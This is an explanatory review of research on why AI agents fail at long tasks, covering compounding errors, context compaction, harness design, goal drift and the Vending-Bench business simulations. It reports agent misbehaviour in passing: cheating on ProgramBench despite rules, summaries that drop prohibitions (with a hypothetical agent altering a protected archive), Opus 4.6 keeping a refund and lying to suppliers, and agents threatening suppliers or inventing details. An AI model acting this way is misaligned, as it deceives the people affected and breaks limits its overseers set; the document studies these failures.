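Sinha and colleagues reply that the models knew the method but failed to execute it, since they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) adds that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule. It also reports a preliminary test in which several leading models wrote programs to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were right, but the models may have remembered them, since the Hanoi program is a textbook exercise. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises the possibility that models instead gave up on large puzzles because the full list of moves would not fit within the output limit.

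Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of the execution argument. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so an unlucky pick becomes likely over hundreds of moves. With random picks, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine disks. When they made it always take the most likely token, it solved no eight-disk puzzles. They concluded that random picks were not the main cause of failure.

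But a model can still make errors without the randomness, because its most likely token can be wrong. An eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, so R1's 18.2% success rate corresponds to getting each move right about 99.3% of the time. At the same accuracy per move, R1 would solve only 3% of nine-disk puzzles, which need 511 moves. A small, constant error rate would therefore produce roughly this sudden collapse between eight and nine disks.

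The reply from Sinha and colleagues works for the Tower of Hanoi but fits the other puzzles badly. Shojaee and colleagues point out that models also collapsed on River Crossing, where people must cross in a small boat under certain restrictions, with solutions of only 11 moves, and on Checker Jumping with solutions of 24. An agent that gets each move right 99.3% of the time would complete 11 moves in 93% of attempts, so the models probably had trouble finding the right moves at all on these puzzles.

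### What recovery is worth

In all of these puzzles, a single wrong move counts as failure, but an agent at work can often go back and fix its mistakes. In Miranda's model, an agent is either on track or off track. If e is the chance of leaving the track at each step and r is the chance of returning to it, the share of time on track settles at r/(r + e).

With a 1% chance of error and a 20% chance of repair at each step, an agent is on track 0.2/0.21, or about 95%, of the time, and it gets close to that level within about ten steps. Self-conditioning would lower that percentage by making repair less likely. If the chance of repair fell to 2%, the agent would be on track only two-thirds of the time.

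Permanent errors, such as a payment to the wrong customer that nobody can reverse, still accumulate. If they make up 5% of all errors, an agent with a 1% error rate per step makes none in about 78% of 500-step runs. The table gives the results for other combinations.

| Chance of error per step | Share of errors that are permanent | 500-step runs with no permanent error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0.7% |
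| 1% | 45% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 61% |

An agent that makes ten times as many errors but can undo nearly all of them does better than a careful agent that can undo none. Halving the error rate has the same effect on the last column as halving the share of errors that can't be undone, but that share is often much easier to change. The company moving its billing program can keep backups, run the old and new systems side by side and require approval before money moves, all without a better model. For long work, detecting and reversing errors therefore matters more than the error rate.

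Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks and marked where each error began and whether the agent later fixed it without help. Agents fixed 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though one took 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 65.9% of its desktop errors, up from 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

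Agents fixed many errors immediately and never fixed others, which doesn't fit a constant chance of repair. With a 20% chance at every step, the typical repair would also take about three steps, but almost every error would eventually be fixed. If the 45% of desktop errors that went unfixed were all permanent, an agent with a 1% error rate would get through 500 steps without a permanent error only a tenth of the time, as in the table. This estimate is too low, because some runs ended before a repair could happen and some errors did little damage. Agents that fixed none of their errors still completed 20.6% of their tasks. Those that fixed all of them completed 60.0%, but those that fixed only some completed 18.0%, so one remaining error was apparently often enough to make a task fail.

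Duan and colleagues also found that after an agent had fixed one error, it fixed 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of other types. The repaired mistake may have served as a useful example, which would be the opposite of self-conditioning. But the types of error that an agent had already fixed once may just have been easier to fix.

### Cleaning up the record

If seeing past errors causes an agent to make new ones, deleting those errors from its history may help. This worked in the running-total experiment, where the total existed only in the text, so correcting the text corrected everything. But if an agent has written a wrong value into a database, editing its history leaves that value in place.

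Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continue 319 unfinished planning tasks in which an earlier agent had saved a wrong value. With the history unchanged, the models got 50% of the next few values right. In most cases, the values scored included the one the earlier agent had got wrong. When they rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have saved the correct value, the figure fell to 44%, even though the models could now see the correct value. When they left the error visible and added a note explaining it and giving the correct value, the figure rose to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no useful content.

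The agent did worse with the cleaned history, probably in part because the history now marked the faulty entry as finished. A model that merely copied what it saw should have done better. A wrong value also does more harm when the agent has reason to trust its record, and the agent can have such a reason without any tampering. In 393 of the 1,074 original runs in which the agent declared the task done, the saved plan contained a wrong value, and the agent had received a message confirming that this value was set.

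The note helped mostly with the entry it named, and it gave the correct value for that entry. In a further test, a note that pointed out the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect. So knowing that something is wrong may not help an agent much unless it can also work out what is right.

### A million steps without an error

A system can also avoid the need for recovery by catching each error before anything depends on it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a system called MAKER to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in thinking.

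On Tower of Hanoi puzzles, MAKER makes a separate call to the model for every move. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The call includes no other history, so the model has no earlier errors to imitate. In trials on single moves, the error rate stayed about the same regardless of the number of disks. This supports the view that models fail at large Hanoi puzzles because the puzzles take so many moves, since the individual moves don't get harder.

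A low error rate per move is still not enough for a million moves. At one error in a thousand, the chance of a perfect run is effectively zero. MAKER therefore asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

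Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes (k = 3). With a 99.9% chance that each vote is correct (p), a wrong move is chosen about once in a billion moves, and the whole run succeeds 99.9% of the time. If p were 99%, a three-vote lead would give a 34% chance of a perfect run, and a four-vote lead would raise it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total number of votes rises only slightly faster than the number of moves.

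Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority votes on the running total. Models that answer without reasoning usually get two additions in a row wrong, so taking more votes only confirms the mistake. Votes also help less when the model gets the same step wrong every time. In two trial runs over 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times, but in the full run one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, so they discarded long or badly formatted answers and asked again. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

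The steps also have to be small, because two calls would rarely agree on every move in a long series, and the number of calls needed for voting would grow exponentially with the length of the series. Once a wrong move has won the vote, no later step can detect it. *LEAD* (2026), which tests the same one-move-per-call method as a baseline, notes that discarding the history eliminates errors that build up through the context. Doing so also removes the evidence an agent would need to trace a mistake to its source.

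The Tower of Hanoi meets these conditions unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, which allows exactly one correct move from each position, so a program can compare answers character by character. Two good translations of a billing file will almost never match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues suggest letting another model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model can be wrong too, and if every copy misreads the same tax rule, the misreading will win the vote. The puzzle's current state is also easy to pass on, because the positions of its 20 disks fit on one line of a prompt. For the 240th billing file, somebody has to work out which decisions from the previous 239 to include in the next prompt.

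## Keeping track of a task that outgrows the context window

An agent starting on the 240th billing file needs to know the company's requirements, which files are finished and the current state of the system, for example that the test server stopped working yesterday. It also needs to know what was decided earlier and why, because an agent that doesn't know why the new program uses whole cents may switch to decimals when a file is difficult to handle.

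A rough estimate shows when all this stops fitting in the context window. Suppose the program has 300 files of 200 lines, and each line takes ten tokens. The agent uses 2,000 tokens to read a file, 2,000 to write the new version, and 2,000 for reasoning, commands and test results. That makes 6,000 tokens per file and 1.8 million for the whole job. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists windows of about a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would fill at about the 167th file. GPT-5.3-Codex has a window of 400,000, which would fill at the 67th. Real agents also reread files and redo failed work, so their windows would fill sooner.

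### Information that is present but unused

A larger window would only help if the model could use everything in it. Language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. For each new token, the model scores every earlier token for relevance and turns the scores into weights that add up to one, so a relevant token competes with all the others. In a simplified case with one relevant token, n irrelevant ones and a gap of s between their scores, the relevant token's weight is

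e^s / (e^s + n).

If s is 8, the relevant token gets 75% of the weight among 1,000 irrelevant tokens but only 3% among 100,000. Real models run many of these lookups at once and can learn larger gaps, so the formula doesn't predict their accuracy, but it shows how a fact can be in the context and have almost no influence.

The influential 2024 paper "Lost in the Middle" showed that models often overlooked facts in the middle of a long input. In such tests, models usually received all the text at once and answered a question about it, whereas an agent gathers its own text through hundreds of tool calls.

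*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents under these conditions. It used 15 office and data tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from course pages and emails, and increased the amount of data behind each one without changing the instructions. The last column below, calculated from the formula p^n, shows how Claude Opus 4.5 would have done if its chance of error had been the same for every token of data.

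| Data in the task (tokens) | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 72% | 96% | 96% |
| 32,000 | 60% | 84% | 85% |
| 64,000 | 52% | 65% | 72% |
| 128,000 | 39% | 34% | 52% |
| 256,000 | 21% | 15% | 27% |

The larger versions of the tasks also contain more work. A timetable with more courses, for example, has more entries to get wrong. Up to 64,000 tokens, this extra work explains most of the fall in Opus's score. Above 64,000, Opus did clearly worse than a constant error rate predicts. But its window holds only 200,000 tokens, and its attempts at the 128,000-token tasks averaged 433,000, so the harness was discarding the oldest text. GPT-5.2 has a window twice as large and did far better than a constant error rate predicts, probably because most of its failures at 8,000 tokens were on tasks it found hard at any size.

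Once the data passed 96,000 tokens, most models also stopped making more tool calls as the data grew, although there was more to read. One agent searching a shop's catalogue of more than 200 products fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped. Another correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46. The wrong number could be an ordinary slip, but a constant rate of slips doesn't explain why agents left more of the data unread.

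Irrelevant history can also distract an agent. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split web tasks in two, so that the second half made sense only to an agent that remembered the first. Between the halves, they inserted records of unrelated tasks, bringing the history to as much as 150,000 tokens. Success rates fell from 40 to 50% without these records to below 10% in the worst cases. GPT-4.1 dropped from 44.4% to 2.7%, while o4-mini, which reasons before it acts, dropped from 46.2% to 21.2%.

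Many agents lost the objective and carried on with the last unrelated task. Others got stuck in loops, repeating a useless action until they ran out of steps, as GPT-4.1 did in 44% of its attempts. In 72% of attempts, GPT-4.1 never got back to the right website, which is how Chung and colleagues define a retrieval failure. These counts don't support the contrast drawn in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of agent failures (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), which describes the results as lost objectives and loops "rather than" failures to retrieve information.

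The results probably exaggerate the effect of length, because the inserted records also left the agent on an unrelated website and it had to find its way back before continuing. The mix of errors showed no clear trend as the history grew.

Models can lose track even in short conversations. This matters for the billing migration because a company rarely states every requirement on the first day. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) took complete instructions for tasks such as writing a function or solving a word problem, and had a simulated user reveal them piece by piece. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, the average score fell from 90% to 65%. When the models got the same pieces in one message, they did about 95% as well as with the original instructions, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

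Most of the drop in performance came from unreliability. The models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. The models tended to answer before they had all the information, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own wrong answers.

Laban and colleagues also tried restating every requirement at the end of the conversation, which raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%. The model scored 90.9% when it got the same list with no conversation before it. The earlier conversation therefore lowered the score even when the model had every requirement, which is a good reason to start a fresh session once the requirements are clear. These models are now old, and their successors may do better.

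### Compaction

When a task outgrows the window, most harnesses use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the trajectory with a summary. The agent usually pauses while a model writes the summary, then resumes with it in place of the old text (*Slipstream*, 2026). Some systems, such as *CompactionRL* (2026), also keep the last few turns word for word. According to Salle and colleagues, compaction usually starts when the window is 90 to 95% full, though *Slipstream* describes systems that compact much earlier to avoid losing accuracy in long contexts. If compaction started at 160,000 tokens, the billing migration would go through about 11 compactions.

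Suppose the company says at the start that the agent must not alter the archive of past invoices, because auditors are using it. The agent writes its first summary after 26 files. It lists the finished files, the choice of whole cents and the next file to translate, but leaves out the rule about the archive. For weeks this makes no difference. At the 200th file, the agent notices that the old invoices don't fit the new format and converts them all, and its tests pass. The later summaries could not have restored the rule, because the agent wrote each one from the summary before it and never saw the original instruction again.

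Salle and colleagues measured how often agents lose rules in this way. In one test, ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds a program that it can run but whose code it can't see. The instructions contain three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The harness prompted the agent to preserve constraints in each summary, but the first summary still left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93.

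Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. These differences between models may partly explain the rise from the first summary to the tenth, if the runs with the most compactions came mainly from the models that dropped the most rules.

The study does not show that losing a rule makes an agent break it. The agents that cheated started cheating before the first compaction, when the rules were still in their context. An agent that is already cheating may also have little reason to repeat the rule in its summary, so the cheating could cause the omission.

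Summaries lose some kinds of instruction much more often than others. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues identified 269 constraints that users had given before the context was compacted into a summary. The next summary omitted 6% of the constraints on what to build, 36% of those on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. They attribute this to the model concentrating on what it needs to continue the task, which it can do without remembering a prohibition.

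Compaction did much less damage to test scores. For the two models with million-token windows, it made no clear difference whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. But on PaperBench, a test of reproducing machine-learning research, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the lowest compaction trigger and about 0.60 with triggers of 260,000 tokens or more. Salle and colleagues call such tests "compaction-friendly" because the goal never changes and the agent can reread its work from disk. They used only a few tasks from each test, so they could have missed small effects.

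### Records outside the context

A harness can keep the information somewhere other than the context. The main options preserve different things:

- Version control stores every saved version of the files. It shows what changed and lets the agent undo it, but the reasons are missing unless someone writes them down.
- Tests show what works now. The agent can run them again instead of relying on its memory, though they reveal nothing about a rule that nobody turned into a test.
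- A task list shows what remains, and misleads the agent if it ticks off unfinished work.
- Notes in a file can hold decisions, reasons and prohibitions, as long as the agent thinks to write them.
- Retrieval searches a large store of past text and brings back the relevant passages. The agent has to know that there is something to look for.

The last condition is a serious weakness, because an agent that has lost the rule about the archive has no reason to search for it. This may be why saving the whole history helped so little in one of Salle and colleagues' experiments. Before each compaction, the harness copied the full context to a file and told the agent where to find the file. On PaperBench, this made little difference to the models with million-token windows, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

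Zeng and colleagues compared several additions to a simple harness, using the tasks with 128,000 tokens of data.

| Addition | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Deleting old tool results | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Compaction | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Memory files | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| Calling tools from code | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

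Each figure comes from 75 attempts, so differences of a few points mean little. Memory files seem to have helped the two stronger models. Calling tools from code gave the best or joint best result of these methods for all three models. The agent writes a short program that fetches and filters the data, and only the final result enters its context. A program that loops through every page of a catalogue also won't stop after the first 100 products. This method therefore reduces the amount of text in the context and the number of steps at which the agent can go wrong.

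Companies' own tests can show larger gains. Salle and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that deleting old tool results improved performance on an internal search test by 29%. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the same method improved scores by one to three points. The tasks differ, and outsiders can't examine Anthropic's test.

### Harnesses built for long work

A harness for the billing migration might combine several of these records. In a planning session, the agent would read the company's request and the old program, then write down the requirements, the order of work and a set of tests. Each later session would start with an empty context, so the agent would first read the progress file and run the tests to see what works. It would then translate one or two files, save them to version control and update the progress file. Each session would need only a small fraction of the 1.8 million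 tokens.

LongHorizon-Harness, the system that Ma and colleagues built, divides this work among three roles, each handled by a separate model call. The manager keeps the record of the task and chooses the next piece of work, but can't operate the computer. The executor does that piece in a fresh context, with a 30-minute limit. The auditor inspects the result using tools that can't change it. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor has found evidence for it, regardless of what the executor reports. The manager also receives the original request in every round, so it still has the rule about the archive even if a summary omits it.

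One task was to apply heading styles to a document through a word processor's menus. An agent using the ordinary harness edited the underlying file instead, saw that the headings looked right and stopped, scoring zero. With the three-role system, the executor used the menus, the auditor checked the style of all 15 headings in the file, and the score was 0.89. In another case, an agent using the ordinary harness kept returning to a frozen dialogue box for more than 400 steps. The three-role system recorded the failure and what evidence was still missing, and the next executor looked for that evidence.

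The extra roles raised the same model's success rate from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The system used 24% fewer tokens on these tasks, so extra computation can't explain the gain. On WeaveBench, the computer-use test with the largest gain, it used 2.3 times as many tokens, which may explain some of the improvement. Results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of desktop work, are harder to interpret because the new system could use a command line and the baseline could not.

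Success rates fell in some Terminal-Bench categories, from 92% to 75% in mathematics (on only 12 attempts) and from 79% to 67% in data science. Ma and colleagues suggest that the harness helps less when a task depends on one difficult skill, since an auditor can reject a wrong answer but can't supply an ability the model lacks. They tested only the whole system, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the fresh contexts, the written record or the audit.

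Subagents, which are separate copies of a model with their own contexts, can also hurt performance. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 34.0% of Zeng and colleagues' 128,000-token tasks in a simple harness and 26.7% in Anthropic's Claude Agent framework, which offers subagents and compaction. Delegating work required the model to decide what each subagent needed, and it sometimes did this badly. In some attempts, it launched many subagents to collect coursework details but didn't give them the tools to do so. It then had to do the work itself with much of its context already used, and eventually invented some of the details.

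### Whether the harness solves the problem

Chen and colleagues write that the harness, rather than the model, often limits the length of task an agent can complete. If so, better engineering might entirely remove the problem of lost information. The flat scores in Salle and colleagues' tests support this for work whose state is kept in files, which includes much of the state of a programming project.

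The opposing view is that a harness only moves the problem, because someone still has to decide what to record. I find this more convincing, since writing a summary requires predicting what later work will need. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment in which a GPT-5 agent that compacted its context scored 70.5 on a web-research test, where each answer depends on a few facts, but 0.1 on a test where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. Large parts of a billing migration resemble the web-research test, but a strange rounding rule in the 12th file may look irrelevant until the agent reaches the 240th.

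Moving the problem can still make it much smaller. A company can have the harness repeat its original instructions word for word in every session, which uses perhaps a thousand tokens each time. That would protect the rule about the archive even if the model wrote poor summaries. Discoveries made during the work are harder to protect because nobody knows in advance which will matter.

### Learning what to remember

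Developers can also train models to keep better records. In *CompactionRL*, the model writes its own summaries during reinforcement learning and continues the task from them. If a summary leaves out a file path or a failed command, the model's later actions may fail, and training can then discourage such summaries. According to Salle and colleagues, the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, in a similar way. However, this training rewards the model for recording what affects its score. If no test checks the archive, the model can omit that rule and still get a full score.

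Continual learning is a more ambitious remedy. Developers normally stop changing a model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, before they release it. With continual learning, the weights would keep changing as the agent worked, so after a month it might know the billing program much as a long-serving employee does, without having to keep that knowledge in its context. This would help the agent learn how a particular project works, which is one of the abilities Newman thinks large projects require.

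Chen and colleagues list weights, the context and an external store as the places where an agent's information can persist. Their survey of 1,547 papers has separate categories for research on context and external memory but none for memory in weights, which they discuss only qualitatively. Updating weights is also known to risk overwriting old abilities. And if the agent learned something false about the archive, the company would have trouble finding the mistake in the weights, whereas it could read and correct the false line in a progress file.

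## Holding to a goal and judging what to do next

An agent with a perfect record of the billing migration would still have to decide what to do next. It would have to choose whether to translate the invoices or the customer accounts first. If it found after translating 150 files that the new program was too slow, it would have to patch the design or start again and lose weeks of work. It would also have to judge when the program was good enough to switch over. The first sign of a bad choice might be a customer's complaint months later.

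Short tests contain few decisions like these. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals change as people work, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. A test that a program can score has to leave most of this out, which Naam describes as a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks. In a passage Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, METR's researchers acknowledge that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments" and that few of their tasks involve a limited resource. Witkin concludes that their benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI could replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since a test can leave out judgment and still measure much of the rest of the job.

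### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on running a business in which each decision is easy. The agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, which costs $2 a day. It emails wholesalers to order drinks and snacks, waits for deliveries, stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Its score is its net worth at the end, including unsold stock. A run can use more than 20 million tokens, but the harness shows the model only the latest 30,000 at a time. The agent can save information in a notepad and searchable stores.

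The same model could do very well in one run and fail completely in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 on average over five runs, compared with $907 for o3-mini and $844 for a person who tried it once. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and ended with $476. The other models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.0, all averaged under $600, and four of them averaged less than the $500 they started with.

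Some of the strangest breakdowns began with a misunderstanding about a delivery. In one run, Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived because it was due, and then could not stock the machine. It decided that the business had failed and tried to close it, which the simulation doesn't allow. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, Sonnet reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to a similar misunderstanding by sending a supplier increasingly wild legal threats. In either case, checking again a day later would probably have resolved the problem.

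Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when the agent broke down and when its history first filled the 30,000-token context. They took this to mean that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns. The result is evidence against a sudden failure when the context fills up, but the agent could never see its full history after that point, so a missing fact could have caused trouble at any later time. Whatever started a breakdown, the more striking failure was that the agent rarely noticed that its beliefs about the business were wrong.

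Andon Labs, where Backlund and Petersson work, released a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in November 2025. The agent runs the business for a simulated year and has to deal with late deliveries, refund requests and suppliers who overcharge. The score is the final bank balance, so the results aren't comparable with those of the first version.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
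| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $4,967 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3,839 |
| Grok 4 | $1,999 |
| GPT-5.1 | $1,473 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $574 |

Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and developers have released several stronger models since. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly eight times what Opus 4.6 made. The estimate comes from the people who built the simulation, so a person new to it might earn much less.

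The newer models' failures also look more like bad business decisions. Andon Labs describes GPT-5.1 as too trusting. The model once paid a supplier before receiving the order details, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda at $2.40 each, which left little room for profit. An agent can make mistakes like these even while it tracks its stock and bank balance accurately.

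Opus 4.6 pursued its goal too narrowly. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise the bank balance, and Andon Labs reports that the model promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. It also lied to suppliers to get lower prices. The model held to its stated goal very well but showed poor judgment, and this failure counts as a success when performance is measured by the year-end balance.

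### Drifting from the goal

Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from the objective it was given. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, set a goal such as favouring companies that reduce their emissions. The agent then came under pressure to do something else. In some versions, it spent a period pursuing a different goal, such as profit, before it was supposed to return to the original one.

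Arike and colleagues measured drift by what the agent did with the money. An agent could drift by action, buying shares that conflicted with its goal, or by inaction, keeping conflicting shares it should have sold. All four models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku) drifted to some degree. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a harness designed to help it did best, keeping almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

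Drift by inaction is hard to interpret. An agent that keeps its oil shares after returning to the emissions goal may have come to care more about profit, or it may have bought sensible new shares and forgotten to review the old ones. Both failures would get the same score, but a clear reminder to review the whole fund would probably fix only the forgetting.

Arike and colleagues found that agents became more likely to continue the pattern of their earlier actions as the context got longer, and that this tendency was associated with goal drift. It resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in simple addition, where earlier mistakes led to further mistakes, except that here the agent keeps pursuing an earlier goal.

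A later study, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), supports that reading. It repeated the investment experiment with newer models and found that they mostly kept to their goals, even under pressure. But when a newer model took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, it often continued to drift. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A company that started its billing migration with a cheap model and then gave the difficult files to a better one could therefore have trouble, because the better model would inherit a history full of the cheap one's choices.

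### Planning and exploration

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* comes close to separating length from difficulty because it lengthens the same tasks by controlled amounts. One method inserts steps that no agent can skip, such as permission checks on a computer or filters in a database query. The other combines several independent tasks into one. The paper collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks.

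The number of steps agents could handle depended heavily on the kind of task. The paper describes a robot agent that reliably moves a single coloured cube but fails completely when the task needs three moves in a row, while web agents can cope with the same number of steps. It attributes such failures partly to small errors that compound, but that can't explain the robot's complete failure, because an agent that gets one move right 95% of the time should complete three moves 86% of the time. Either the later moves were harder or the agent could not plan the sequence.

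In the paper, a language model sorted the agents' failures by cause into seven categories, which can overlap. Planning errors include doing things in the wrong order, as when a database agent deletes the backup before it finishes transferring the data. The other categories are misread instructions, false assumptions, unnoticed changes in the environment, limited memory, forgotten constraints and accumulated mistakes. On a sample of 40 trajectories, human annotators agreed with each other moderately well (a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the model agreed with the human labels more closely (0.84).

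Planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks got longer. The paper concludes that larger models alone won't be enough and that agents need better methods for planning, memory and control. The claim about larger models is doubtful, because a longer task has more plans to get wrong and more constraints to forget. An agent is unlikely to forget an instruction in a two-step task. These failures could therefore become more common even if the agent planned and remembered equally well at every length. The paper itself classifies planning errors as a type that also occurs in short tasks.

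In those tasks the agent at least knows what it has to achieve. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues gave agents three environments with hidden rules that they could discover only by experimenting. The billing migration could include a problem of this kind. If the old program gave some customers an undocumented discount, the agent would have to invent test invoices, run them through the old program and work out the rule. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which invoice to try next, and a single result rarely shows whether the agent is getting closer to the rule.

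Runs averaged more than 35,000 tokens and 60 tool calls in the standard setting, and more than 200,000 tokens and 400 calls in the largest. People scored much higher than the agents, which used leading language models of 2025. Luo and colleagues report that simple scaling did not close the gap.

They attribute the failures to "in-context locking", in which an agent becomes stuck on the ideas and habits already in its context, and to a lack of basic abilities the task requires. These causes call for different remedies. An agent stuck on a wrong theory about the discount might do better after a fresh start with only the test results, but one that can't design a good test invoice would fail again.

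### Inconsistency between runs

When an agent makes a healthy profit in one run and contacts the FBI in the next, its failures seem to be partly due to chance. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure the role of chance. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting unpredictably.

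Their method uses a standard result in statistics. Suppose a model answers the same question many times. Its bias is the difference between its average answer and the right one, and its variance is the average squared distance of its answers from their own average. The average squared error is then

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

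incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

If the right answer is 100 and a model always outputs 110, its squared error is 100 and all of it is bias, so its incoherence is 0. If it outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half, its squared error is also 100, but its average output is 100, so none of the error is bias and its incoherence is 1.

They applied versions of this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. They also trained small models to imitate a mathematical optimisation procedure step by step. In every case, the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even among attempts at the same question, unusually long attempts were more incoherent than short ones.

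Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones. The larger optimisation models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably, so their incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

There is good reason to doubt that conclusion, because incoherence is the proportion of total error that comes from variance, and it can rise while a model becomes more predictable. If bias² falls from 90 to 5 and variance from 10 to 5, incoherence rises from 10% to 50%, even though variance has halved and total error has fallen by 90%.

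The problem is worse for a task that an agent either passes or fails. If it passes with probability q, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, bias² is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q). These add up to 1 − q, so the incoherence, which is the variance divided by that sum, is q. Raising an agent's pass rate from 10% to 80% therefore raises its incoherence from 10% to 80%. Averaging over many tasks weakens this link, but a larger model may still look less coherent just because it sometimes succeeds where a smaller one always failed.

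That arithmetic doesn't explain the result on longer reasoning, since models tend to reason longest on hard questions, where low pass rates would lower incoherence. A simpler explanation is that models think longer when they are unsure, which also makes their answers vary. Comparing attempts at the same question removes some of this effect, but not all of it, since an attempt may be long because the model got confused.

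The measure is also weak evidence about long-term goals, because it compares the results of separate runs and doesn't follow the agent through any one of them. Suppose the billing agent designs the new program for speed in one run and for easy maintenance in another, and sticks to its choice for three weeks each time. If only one of the designs meets the company's needs, the agent counts as incoherent, even though it was consistent within each run. An agent that threatened its suppliers in every run would count as coherent, because it did the same thing each time.

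Hägele and colleagues also gave their models little opportunity to pursue a long-term goal of their own. Most of the tasks had a known right answer, and a model that varies in how it answers science questions might still pursue a plan steadily. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues that the conclusions go beyond the experiments. The "Hot Mess" paper is better evidence that one successful run is a poor guide to whether the next will succeed, which Vending-Bench had already suggested.

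### Research judgment

METR measures time horizons mostly on tasks with clear answers, so its November 2026 update added some tasks without clear answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how far AI could speed up AI research, which depends on choosing good questions as well as writing code.

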